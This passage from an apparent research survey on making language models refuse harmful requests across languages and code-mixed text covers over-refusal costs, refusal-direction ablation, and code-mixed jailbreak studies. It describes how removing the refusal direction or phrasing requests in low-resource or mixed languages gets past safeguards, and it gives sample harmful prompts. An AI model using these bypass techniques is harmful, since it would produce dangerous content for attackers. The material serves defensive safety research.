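Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MULBERE*, extended this method to several languages. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, on English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic in turn. In each language, they ran the two-step procedure on translated harmful requests, then trained on ordinary chat to preserve the model's general ability. They used Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese only for testing.

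The test used direct harmful requests, each in a single language. The table shows attack success rates for the original model, the same method with English data only, and the better version of MULBERE. The last column gives the accuracy of the automatic grader, an English-centred model, on answers to harmless requests.

| Language | Original (%) | English only (%) | MULBERE (%) | Grader accuracy (%) |
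|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 76 |
| Spanish | 4.5 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 59 |
| Korean | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 40 |
| Arabic | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 25 |
| Swahili | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Amharic | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mandarin (not trained) | 5.5 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 47 |
| Greek (not trained) | 5.9 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 28 |
| Vietnamese (not trained) | 5.8 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 64 |

Dunca and colleagues report a 75% reduction in harmful answers in the languages they trained on. But in their table, 75% is the reduction in the average over all nine languages, from 4.1% to 1.0%, and the reduction for the six trained languages is 67%. The 85% reduction in the held-out languages is encouraging, although English-only training had already removed most of the harmful answers in Greek.

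All of these rates are low to begin with. The graders scored a sample of 100 requests per language, so the improvement in English amounts to about two requests. The Swahili and Amharic results are probably meaningless. A grader that scores 0% on harmless answers in those languages may be unable to tell when the model has carried out a request, which would explain why even the original model looks almost perfectly safe there. Llama-2 may also have understood very little Swahili or Amharic.

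The better version used English for its ordinary chat data. A version with chat data translated into each language reduced the average rate by only 53%. Dunca and colleagues blame the smaller reduction on poor machine translation, which turned one Greek answer into a few words repeated over and over.

### The cost in over-refusal

Dunca and colleagues tested general ability on MMLU, where scores changed little, but didn't measure over-refusal. A model can do well on multiple-choice exams and still refuse a reasonable question about medicines. The nearest evidence comes from studies of the English method. Sheshadri and colleagues found that compliance with harmless requests fell after training from 97.6% to 96.2% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 100% to 99.8% for Llama-3-8B.

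*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger side effects on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that deliberately resemble harmful ones. The older method raised false refusals from 10.0% to 38.4% for Llama-3-8B, from 5.6% to 21.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.2% to 4.7% for Mistral-7B. Chen and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to tune it carefully, and they used different training data. But their method also nearly doubled Llama-3-8B's false refusals, to 19.5%. MULBERE probably also increases false refusals, possibly by more in languages where the model already separates harmful from harmless requests poorly.

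### Covering mixtures that nobody wrote

Word-level training can cover only the languages, phrases and spellings that its program can produce. In return, a developer can read the examples and correct them, and they may teach the model words it didn't know. Changes to activations need no dictionary or translation, and in principle they could stand in for any mixture. If x′ is a mixed version of the request x, the training covers it when

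$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le \varepsilon$$

that is, when mixing the languages moves the activations no further than the changes the model trained on. The condition is only approximate, since δ has one vector for each token of the original request and a mixed version will often have more tokens.

There is some evidence that activation training carries over between languages. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the older method, using English training data, reduced harmful scores on a multilingual set of requests by more than half for all three models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a related method that removes the refusal direction at random during training, so that the model learns to refuse without relying on it. Attacks succeeded less often in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, without training data in those languages.

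The older method worked less well against other disguises, lowering Llama-3-8B's harmful score only from 22.3 to 19.2 on one of them. Chen and colleagues trained against 64 changes at once, and the score fell to 8.3. They warn, however, that adding vectors covers only the neighbourhood of each request. A language that the model barely knows may lie outside that neighbourhood, and the model can't learn what a Yorùbá word means from a shifted English activation.

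In a short literature search, I found no study that tests adversarial safety training on mixed-language prompts, and none that directly compares the word and activation methods. For mixtures of English with well-represented languages, activation training looks more promising, because the model can already interpret the words and mainly has to refuse more reliably. For lower-resource languages, I expect it to work only alongside mixed or translated examples, such as those used in ordinary refusal training. Before training, a developer could check this with little compute by measuring how far mixed versions of a few hundred requests move the activations and comparing that distance with ε.

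## Whether mixed-language training aligns internal representations

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers usually average a sentence's token vectors at one layer to get a single representation of the sentence. Two languages are aligned if sentences with the same meaning have similar representations in both. Alignment is a common explanation for why mixed-language training transfers abilities across languages. It is also the main reason to hope that refusals will transfer, because if a harmful request in Yorùbá has nearly the same representation as its English version, the later layers should process the two similarly.

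### Ways to measure alignment

The simplest measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A high value means little by itself, because a model's vectors often have a large component in common. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the parts that distinguish them are perpendicular. The gap between the average similarity of translated pairs and that of random pairs is more informative.

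Translation retrieval avoids this problem by ranking. For each English sentence, a program sorts a pool of, say, Chinese sentences by similarity and counts a success if the true translation comes first. The score depends on the size of the pool, since guessing succeeds 9% of the time against ten wrong candidates but only 0.1% of the time against a thousand. Some sentences are also "hubs", which lie close to almost everything and crowd out the right answers. The usual correction is

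$$c_{ij} = 2s_{ij} - r_i - r_j$$

where s_ij is the cosine similarity of English sentence i and Chinese sentence j, and each r is a sentence's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose the true translation has a similarity of 0.70 and an r of 0.60, while a hub has 0.72 and 0.70. The hub wins on plain cosine. After the correction the translation wins, because 1.40 − 0.60 = 0.80 beats 1.44 − 0.70 = 0.74 (the English sentence's own r is the same in both cases).

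Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of representations. Subtract each set's average from its vectors, and let K_ij be the dot product of the vectors for sentences i and j in the first set and L_ij their dot product in the second. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2 \; \sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. It is high when sentences that are close together in one set are also close together in the other. Researchers use it to compare two languages, two layers or two models. Rotating one set doesn't change the result, so English and Chinese can have a high CKA while occupying different regions of the space.

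Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, applied several measures to the same small models, some trained on plain text and some partly on mixed text:

| Measure | English–Dutch, plain → mixed | English–Chinese, plain → mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval among 997 sentences (%) | 84 → 91 | 7 → 68 |
| Cosine gap | 0.09 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.10 |
| CKA | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.56 → 0.63 |

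In models trained without mixed-language data, CKA is not much lower for English and Chinese than for English and Dutch, but retrieval nearly always fails for Chinese and usually succeeds for Dutch. Mixed-language training raised CKA for English and Chinese by 0.07 and increased retrieval accuracy almost tenfold.

Retrieval scores can also overstate a change in alignment. The plain models typically ranked the correct Chinese translation about 105th out of 997, while guessing would rank it around 499th. Their representations were therefore already partly aligned, and mixed training improved the alignment enough for many translations to rank first. The table's figures also come from the layer where the mixed models retrieved best, which slightly favors those models.

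### Two studies of English and Chinese

Rooryck and colleagues built their models for BabyLM, a competition that limits training data to about 100 million words, meant to resemble the amount a child hears. They split this budget equally between English, Dutch and Chinese. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote a third of the documents with word-level switches and translated about half of the sentences in another third, while the last third was unchanged. The comparison models trained on the original versions of the same documents. All the models have about 98 million parameters, and the researchers trained eight per condition, with different random starting points.

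They also trained models on other versions of the text to find out which part of it mattered. The table gives retrieval scores averaged over the upper layers and the average score on the competition's benchmark. All these models trained on their documents in random order.

| Training text | English–Dutch (%) | English–Chinese (%) | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 78.5 | 5.4 | 46.44 |
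| Both kinds of mixing | 88.8 | 65.5 | 46.55 |
| Word-level mixes only | 85.5 | 48.1 | 46.59 |
| Sentence-level mixes only | 86.1 | 46.6 | 46.70 |
| Documents followed by a translation | 86.0 | 25.3 | 46.56 |
| Words replaced with random foreign words | 76.2 | 4.2 | 46.08 |

The translation row bears on whether the gains come from mixing languages or merely from having translated content, a question that the curriculum of Yoo and colleagues left open. Documents followed by a full translation raised English–Chinese retrieval to 25.3%, while word-level mixes, in a similar share of the corpus, raised it to 48.1%. Different models wrote the translations and the mixes, which may explain some of the difference. Still, mixing seems to add something of its own, as the SynCS paper also reported. A Chinese word inside an English sentence has to fit the English words next to it, whereas a translation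 at the end of a document is far from the words it matches.

Inserting random foreign words did not help at all, so the mixing has to connect the languages by meaning. The connection also extends to words that DeepSeek did not swap. Rooryck and colleagues ranked candidate translations for 1,102 matched word pairs, and mixed training moved the correct translation up by 6.4 percentile points for words that had appeared as insertions and by 4.5 points for words that never had. This is encouraging for dictionary methods, because their dictionaries often lack the dangerous words, but the study used ordinary vocabulary and took its mixtures from DeepSeek, a much better source than a dictionary.

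Another set of models trained on word-level mixes, then sentence-level mixes, then plain single-language documents. English–Chinese retrieval rose during the two mixed stages and stayed high through ten passes over the plain documents. It ended at 61.4%, compared with 5.5% for models trained only on plain text in the same order. A developer could therefore finish training on single-language text without undoing the alignment.

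Mixing had a tiny effect on ability. In this order, it raised the benchmark score from 46.36 to 46.72, which is statistically significant, but the gain over plain text in random order (46.44) is not. Better alignment also did not go with better scores. The models with the highest English–Chinese retrieval, 65.5%, scored slightly lower on the benchmark than those trained only on sentence-level mixes, which reached 46.6%.

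*Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, by Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn, reached the opposite result for Chinese with models of almost the same design. They trained separate English–Dutch and English–Chinese models on text in which a program had used dictionaries to swap about 10% of the words. Two of the four versions reduced the swapping rate to zero by the end of training, and two swapped only nouns, verbs and adjectives. Retrieval accuracy among 1,000 candidates rose from 13.9% without mixing to between 17.2% and 30.5% with it for English to Dutch, but fell from 5.6% to under 3% for English to Chinese. Cosine similarity between English words and their Chinese translations rose, but so did the similarity between random pairs of words.

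The two studies disagree partly because they measured alignment differently. Without any mixing, English–Dutch retrieval was about 79% in Rooryck and colleagues' study and 14% in Huang and colleagues'. Differences in training can hardly explain this gap, since Huang and colleagues gave their models more text per language. Rooryck and colleagues averaged the scores of the upper layers and corrected for hubs, while Huang and colleagues averaged the input token embeddings and ranked sentences by plain cosine similarity. In Rooryck and colleagues' study, mixing hardly changed the input embeddings. Its largest effects came a few layers in, which Huang and colleagues seem not to have measured.

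That can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell on a test that doesn't involve vectors. The test presents pairs of Chinese sentences, and the model should prefer the grammatical one in each pair. Guessing scores 50%, and both studies' plain models scored about 76%. The mixed models of Huang and colleagues fell to between 54.5% and 56.0%, while those of Rooryck and colleagues stayed between 74% and 77%. So the dictionary mixtures damaged the model's Chinese.

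The most likely cause is how the researchers made the dictionaries. Competition rules barred pretrained tools, so they split the Chinese into single characters and extracted word pairs from about 500,000 lines of translated subtitles. They recovered some longer words afterwards, but 火车 (train) consists of the characters for "fire" and "vehicle", and a program that replaces only the first one writes "fire车". Wrong words alone probably don't explain a 20-point drop, since the random foreign words in the other study lowered scores on the same test by only 3.5 points, although they affected only a third of the documents. Breaking up words may be more harmful. It is also odd that the versions whose training ended on plain text didn't recover.

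Huang and colleagues suggest that mixing works best between similar languages, but acknowledge that noisy dictionaries may be part of the reason. Both studies include English and Chinese, which are distant languages, and mixtures from a language model aligned them well. Distance therefore seems to matter mainly because it makes good mixtures harder to produce. For a lower-resource language with a poor dictionary and no model that writes it fluently, the second study may be the better guide.

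### Where mixed text sits between its languages

Both studies asked whether mixed training brings the representations of two single languages together. Where mixed sentences fall among these representations also matters, since many of a bilingual person's requests will be mixed. In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) collected 21,139 sentences, largely from social media, in romanized Hindi–English, English, and Hindi in its own script, using Google Translate where the Hindi was missing. They then tested retrieval, with ten wrong candidates of similar length for each sentence, in mBERT, XLM-R and versions of both that other researchers had pretrained further on mixed text.

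The table shows last-layer results for the XLM-R family, averaged over the two directions of each pair. "Aligned" models also went through the extra training stage described below.

| Model | English–mixed (%) | English–Hindi (%) | Hindi–mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 50.6 | 56.6 | 39.4 |
| Further pretraining, romanized | 68.5 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Further pretraining, Hindi script included | 89.7 | 84.1 | 75.3 |
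| XLM-R, aligned | 55.1 | 54.0 | 47.7 |
| Romanized version, aligned | 85.6 | 72.9 | 63.2 |

In plain XLM-R, mixed text is closer to English than to Hindi, but English and Hindi are closer to each other than either is to mixed text. Pretraining on romanized mixed text brought English and mixed text closer together but cut the English–Hindi alignment score by more than half. Mazumder and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between adapting to mixed text and keeping the single languages aligned. But the version whose pretraining included Hindi script improved on all three pairs, so the trade-off seems to come largely from the script. A model that sees Hindi words mostly in Latin letters gets little training signal linking them to the same words in Devanagari. Developers who generate romanized mixed text for safety training should probably include native-script versions too.

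The position of mixed text relative to its two languages also depends on the layer. Averaged over all layers of plain XLM-R, the three scores are almost equal (68.1, 68.4 and 66.6). Mixed text moves away from its two languages mainly in the last layer. Other tests suggest that the models process mixed sentences mostly through English. English words influenced the result more than Hindi words did, and knowing the representation of the English translation reduced uncertainty about the mixed sentence's representation more than knowing that of the Hindi translation. Knowing both reduced it most.

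To pull all three versions together, Mazumder and colleagues added a term to the usual pretraining loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + 0.05 \cdot \frac{1}{3}\big[(1 - \cos(e, h)) + (1 - \cos(e, c)) + (1 - \cos(h, c))\big]$$

Here e, h and c are the vectors of the English, Hindi and mixed versions of a sentence, and the program averages the bracketed expression over a batch. The term rewards the model for bringing these vectors closer together, but only the ordinary loss discourages it from moving unrelated sentences together too. Two alternatives that push unrelated sentences apart gave similar results.

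The overall score is the average retrieval rate minus one penalty for differences between retrieval directions and another for differences between language pairs. For mBERT, it rose from 14.2 to 51.0. About half of that gain came from average retrieval improving from 45% to 64%, and nearly all the rest came from the two directions becoming more equal. XLM-R improved only from 39.5 to 47.5, and its English–Hindi retrieval fell slightly. The version that had already seen both scripts hardly changed (73.1 to 73.5). Much of the benefit may come from the translations, since a model trained on the same translated sentences without the extra term also did well.

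The alignment stage carried over to classification, though the evidence is indirect. The main results for sentiment and hate speech are scores for consistency across languages:

| Model | Sentiment, before → after | Hate speech, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.401 → 0.490 | 0.522 → 0.595 |
| XLM-R | 0.572 → 0.599 | 0.631 → 0.670 |

A classifier can be consistent across languages without being accurate, for example by missing the same abusive message in three languages. Hate-speech detection is the closest of these tasks to safety, but it only requires a model to recognize harm, while a chat model must also act on that recognition.

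### Refusal directions and their transfer

Researchers can study the acting part separately through the refusal direction. To find it, they take the average activation for harmful requests at some layer and token position and subtract the average for harmless ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harm}}} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{safe}}} h(x)$$

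They compute this at many layers and positions, then keep the direction whose removal reduces refusals most. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of every activation that lies along it. Adding the direction at one layer makes the model refuse more.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested refusal directions on requests machine-translated from English into 13 languages. Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance, the share of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse, in every language where it had been low. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked almost as well, with compliance near or above 90% across the languages. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

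A shared direction didn't make the languages equally safe. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yorùbá. Wang and colleagues explain this by how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but their measure of separation evidently doesn't capture something that matters for refusal. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yorùbá and 0.22 in German, yet it complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German.

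Yorùbá was the only clearly lower-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the procedure in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows compliance (%) after removing a direction taken from each language.

| Source of the direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
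| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Transfer is asymmetric. The English direction controls refusal in all four languages, while the Bashkir one has almost no effect in English and lowers compliance in Bashkir itself. High figures in the last two columns need care, because the model was already complying with nearly everything. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

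$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

For the English direction in Bashkir, this is (0.977 − 0.879)/(1 − 0.879), or 0.81. For the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, it is only 0.13, although compliance afterwards was 89.5%.

Ivanova concludes that directions from the two least safe languages don't reliably affect refusal in any language. By the same formula, however, the Tajik direction scores 0.63 in Belarusian and 0.30 in English, so it contains some of the refusal signal. The Bashkir direction scores only 0.25 and 0.01, so it contains much less. This is roughly what the extraction method should produce, because if a model seldom refuses in Bashkir, the difference between its averages for harmful and harmless requests will mostly reflect what the requests are about.

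The title of the 2025 paper limits its claim to safety-aligned languages, and Ivanova's results are compatible with that limit. The more useful finding for developers is that adding the English refusal direction lowered compliance with harmful requests from 24.7% to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. At the layer where the English direction works best, the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to it, and the two lined up better several layers later. The prompt translations are also less certain, since Ivanova relied on Russian, Turkish and Farsi to verify them.

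### When a model detects harm and still complies

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto, reports that harmfulness remained detectable in the activations even as refusal fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in lower-resource ones. This is evidence against taking a low silhouette score to mean that a model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

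The two findings can both be true, because silhouette scores use every dimension, while a linear classifier needs only the one that separates the groups. Suppose the averages for harmful and harmless requests differ by 6 along one dimension, and that within each group, requests have a standard deviation of 1 along that dimension and each of 100 others. A classifier would be right almost every time. But two harmful requests would typically be about √202 = 14.2 apart, and a harmful and a harmless one about √238 = 15.4 apart, so the silhouette score would be about (15.4 − 14.2)/15.4 = 0.08. That is close to the 0.085 that Ivanova measured for Yorùbá.

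Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, studied both stages, detecting harm and refusing, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their benchmark covers 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by the amount of available training data. In the top three tiers, a linear classifier could usually recognize harmful requests from the activations, with an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one) of at least 0.85. Several third-tier languages still had high attack success rates. In the fourth tier, the harm signal in the activations was weaker, and in the late layers the classifier did little better than chance on Yorùbá and Zulu.

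Ifebi and colleagues also compared the directions that classifiers use to detect harm in different languages. An angle of 0° means a language uses the same directions as English, and 90° means its directions are unrelated to English's. The angles were 40–65° for the best-resourced languages and 85–90° for the least-resourced. They conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact in these languages but receives too weak a signal to trigger it.

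The angles deserve some caution because each classifier's direction is poorly determined, having been learned from 770 requests in a space of several thousand dimensions. Even two English classifiers trained on different requests would not match exactly. In a separate analysis in the same paper, which is easier to interpret, Ifebi and colleagues looked for up to five directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in English. The main direction also separated them in other languages, by a margin of 5.3 in Qwen (9.7 in English) and 0.75 in Llama (2.8 in English), but it failed in the fourth tier. The other four had margins near or below zero outside English. Methods that strengthen refusal along a direction can therefore rely on only the main one across languages.

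For mixed requests, the benchmark translates only the words that make a request harmful and leaves the rest in English. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82% of the mixed Yorùbá requests and 100% of the fully translated ones. The benchmark counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, so these figures would include the off-target answers that Akinode and colleagues scored separately. Results for mixed requests varied less between tiers than results for full translations. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that mixing interferes with how the model identifies the language of a request. The angles and classifier scores come from fully translated requests, so this remains a hypothesis.

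### What closer representations can do for refusals

If refusal depends on one shared direction, there is a simple way to see when alignment should carry it over. Let r be the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and suppose that the model refuses when the activation h(x) has a component along r above some threshold. For a request x and a translated or mixed version x′, the two components can differ by no more than the distance between the activations:

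$$|r \cdot h(x') - r \cdot h(x)| \le \|h(x') - h(x)\|$$

If an English request exceeds the refusal threshold at a given layer by 10, and training brings the request's two language versions within 10 of each other at that layer, the model will refuse both. Alignment this close would also carry over false refusals from English, and it can't add refusals that the model doesn't make in English.

The usual alignment scores don't establish that the versions are this close. Two vectors of length 100 with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are still 20 apart, twice the margin in this example. Retrieval accuracy is even weaker evidence about refusal, because a model mainly has to match topics and details to find the right translation. It could get much better at this without any change along r, which is one direction among thousands. The alignment term in *Neither Here Nor There* might even reduce safety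 if it also drew harmful and harmless requests together along r.

Yoo and colleagues' curriculum improved Korean exam scores but barely changed attack success on plain Korean. The two BabyLM-scale studies provide no evidence on refusal behavior because their models have no refusal training, and the refusal studies examined finished models without any mixed training. None of these studies measured refusal directions before and after mixed-language training.

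The likely benefit differs by language. In Yorùbá or Zulu, where the harm signal weakens, mixed pretraining might supply the missing connection to English, if someone can produce good mixtures. In languages where the model already detects harm but answers anyway, better alignment may leave the component along r too small, and refusal examples or methods that train the shared safety components directly look more promising. A developer can tell the two cases apart before choosing a method by training a linear classifier on a few hundred translated requests and comparing its accuracy with the model's refusal rate. After training, the developer can check the component along r in each language, which should rise for harmful requests and stay the same for harmless ones.

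## Teaching chat models to refuse mixed-language requests

If a model detects harm in a mixed-language request but answers anyway, the most direct remedy is to fine-tune it on harmful requests rewritten in mixed language and paired with refusals. The right examples depend on why refusals fail on mixed text. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, studied the cause of these failures in three small chat models.

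### Why refusals fail on mixed requests

Banerjee and colleagues built their mixes with the Matrix Language Frame model, a linguistic theory from 1993 in which words of the embedded language can appear only where the grammar of the matrix language permits them. The local language was always the matrix language and made up about 60% of each sentence, with English making up the rest. The questions covered ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish. A generic set of 814 questions covered widely recognized harms such as extremism, and a local set of about 300 covered matters sensitive in one culture, such as caste discrimination. GPT-4o judged each answer harmful or harmless. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the English questions and their mixed versions, averaged over the ten languages.

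| Model | Generic questions, English → mixed (%) | Local questions, English → mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4B | 9.2 → 67.6 | 36.6 → 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 → 49.1 | 74.8 → 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2 → 72.1 | 74.2 → 84.7 |

Llama gave harmful answers to more than 90% of the local questions that mixed English with Hindi or Arabic, but it had already done so for 80% and 77% of the English versions. The generic questions are better evidence that mixing itself raises the rate of harmful answers. Even for those questions, the two rates in each cell may be based on different sets of answers. All the English rates are multiples of 1/74, as they would be with 74 questions per language, while almost none of the mixed rates are. The comparison also has no questions written entirely in Hindi or Arabic, so it can't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of using a language other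 than English.

Other studies have found both larger and smaller effects. Song and colleagues (2025), cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that mixed-language prompts got past the safeguards of GPT-4, now an old model, 40% of the time. *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) tested seven models on Urdu written in Latin letters and found that they detected risky messages less reliably when the text was mixed or romanized. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that romanized and mixed prompts in South Asian languages succeeded less often than others when the model had to answer in JSON. The mixed prompts of Akinode and colleagues mostly did no better than English ones. Mixed text weakens refusals in some models and settings, and a developer should measure the gap before training to close it.

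To find the cause, Banerjee and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that scores each input word by how much it contributed to the model's output. Mistral gave a neutral answer to an English question that blamed immigrants for destruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, "destruction" scored 0.92 and "immigrants" 0.87. In a Hindi–English version, "nuksan" (damage) scored 0.33 and "immigrants" 0.41, and the model accepted the premise. To compare many questions, they ranked the words of each question by score and took the change in the inverse of the rank:

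$$\Delta RI(w) = \frac{1}{\text{rank}_x(w)} - \frac{1}{\text{rank}_{x'}(w')}$$

Here x is the English question, x′ is the mixed one, and w′ is the counterpart of the word w. A word that falls from first place to fourth scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, while one that falls from fourth to seventh scores only 0.11, so the measure mostly reflects changes among the few most influential words. Words such as "parasites" lost influence when the English answer was safe and the mixed answer was harmful, but their influence barely changed when both answers were safe or both were harmful. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that mixing stops the model from recognizing harmful intent.

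The scores don't establish this, because integrated gradients explain one particular output. Harmful words should influence a refusal more than a compliant answer, so their influence would drop whenever a refusal turned into an answer, whatever the reason. The scores would look the same if the model recognized the harm but failed to act on it, which is what Aziz, Hanif and Koto found in lower-resource languages.

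In a second experiment, which is more informative for developers, Banerjee and colleagues translated only a few words of each English question and asked Mistral for a mixed-language answer. To choose the words, they deleted each one in turn and measured how far the question's score from a toxicity classifier fell.

| Question given to Mistral | ASR, Bengali (%) | ASR, Spanish (%) | ASR, ten languages (%) |
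|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| English, most toxic word translated | 28 | 51 | |
| English, two most toxic words translated | 18 | 39 | |
| English, less toxic words translated | | | 64–65 |
| Full grammatical mix | 64 | 76 | 72 |

They infer that the words around a toxic word matter more for refusal than the toxic word itself. But translating the toxic words may have made the questions milder. In one example the program replaced "psychopaths" with the Bengali "pagol", which just means "mad", and Mistral's answer was about mad people. Asking for a mixed-language answer may also explain some of the harmful answers, particularly where the only change was a neutral word such as "fear".

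Banerjee and colleagues suggest selectively translating high-risk words to keep the model behaving safely. The 2025 version of their paper doesn't test any repair (a later version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026). The word-swap results are weak support for this one, since swapping the two most toxic words in Spanish left Mistral with twice its English ASR. The swaps also start from an English question, while a real user's request arrives already mixed. It would be simpler to translate the whole request into English and base the model's refusal decision on that version.

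### Building the training examples

In the word-swap table, Mistral did much better on English questions with one or two dangerous words swapped, as a dictionary program might do, than on full grammatical mixes. This suggests that a training set of such swaps would consist largely of requests the model already refuses. A developer should include mixes in which the local language supplies the grammar, which models also seem to write more naturally than mixes with English grammar. Lemofouet and colleagues mention one method for the problem of softened requests, a translation procedure that Ge and colleagues (2025) designed to preserve toxicity and tested on Singlish.

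A small set of examples shows what the training data has to contain:

| Request | Meaning | Answer to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Padosi ke dog ko poison kaise doon? | How do I poison the neighbour's dog? | Refusal |
| Mere dog ne poison kha liya, kya karoon? | My dog has eaten poison, what should I do? | Help |
| पड़ोसी के कुत्ते को ज़हर कैसे दूँ? | How do I poison the neighbour's dog? | Refusal |
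| मेरे कुत्ते ने ज़हर खा लिया, क्या करूँ? | My dog has eaten poison, what should I do? | Help |

If trained on only the first row, the model could learn wrong rules that fit the data, such as refusing anything that contains the English word "poison" or anything that mixes Hindi and English. The second row contradicts both rules. The last two rows are in plain Hindi, so they give the model practice at finding the danger without any English words.

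The rule "mixed text means refuse" is especially easy to teach by accident. Suppose a developer has 5,000 harmful English requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers, and adds mixed versions of the harmful requests only. Half of the English examples then end in a refusal, and so does every mixed example. The model can predict the right answer to a mixed request just by noticing that it is mixed. Its ASR would fall close to zero on every mixed benchmark, natural or synthetic, and the developer would see the problem only by testing harmless mixed requests. To remove the clue, the data should satisfy

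$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{mixed}) = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{English})$$

which here means adding mixed versions of the 5,000 harmless requests as well. The two groups must also look alike in other ways. If one generator writes the harmful mixes in Latin letters and another writes the harmless ones in Hindi script, the script gives the answer away.

Mistakes in the harmless half can make the model less safe. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, the report of a volunteer project, describes fine-tuning Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmful data. The model's safety got worse after as few as 50 examples in one configuration, and much more slowly in another. Mistranslated harmless requests, like the one about stronger arms, also reduce safety, though probably by less.

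The wording of refusals also affects what the model learns. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained open multilingual models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, the training raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points, because some of the copied answers neither clearly declined nor clearly helped. Removing those answers made the increase smaller. Some messages need a different kind of answer. Jamil and Rafi found the worst failures on messages expressing passive suicidal ideation, such as a wish not to wake up, and a flat refusal would be the wrong reply to these.

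No study covered here compares which language the refusal should be in. An English refusal is the easiest to write and lets the model reuse wording it has already learned, but it teaches the model to answer a Hindi–English request in English, which many users won't want. A refusal in the matrix language gives the model practice in starting a refusal in Hindi. A mixed refusal matches the user's style, but the developer has to generate and check mixed answers as well as mixed requests. Whichever the developer chooses, the helpful answers should follow the same rule. If all the refusals are in English and all the helpful answers are in Hindi, the model may learn to link the language of its answer with whether to refuse, and a user might avoid a refusal by adding "answer in Hindi".

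### Example answers, preference pairs and Singlish

The closest thing to a test of this recipe on natural mixed text is a study of Singlish. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) used SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages, and offensive and harmless comments from Singaporean forums. One harmless comment was "ehhhh i also want lei". Singlish has its own grammar, and not every linguist would call it code-switching, but like mixed text it draws on several languages, including Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

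Lim and colleagues turned forum comments into requests by putting each one into a template, such as an instruction to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the offensive prompts, guided by a list of harmful Singlish terms. The researchers used SEA-Lion's answers as the bad answers to offensive prompts and the good answers to harmless ones. They trained each model on 25,000 examples, half of them harmless.

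They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. The other two use preferences, and both depend on how much more likely an answer y to a request x has become since training began:

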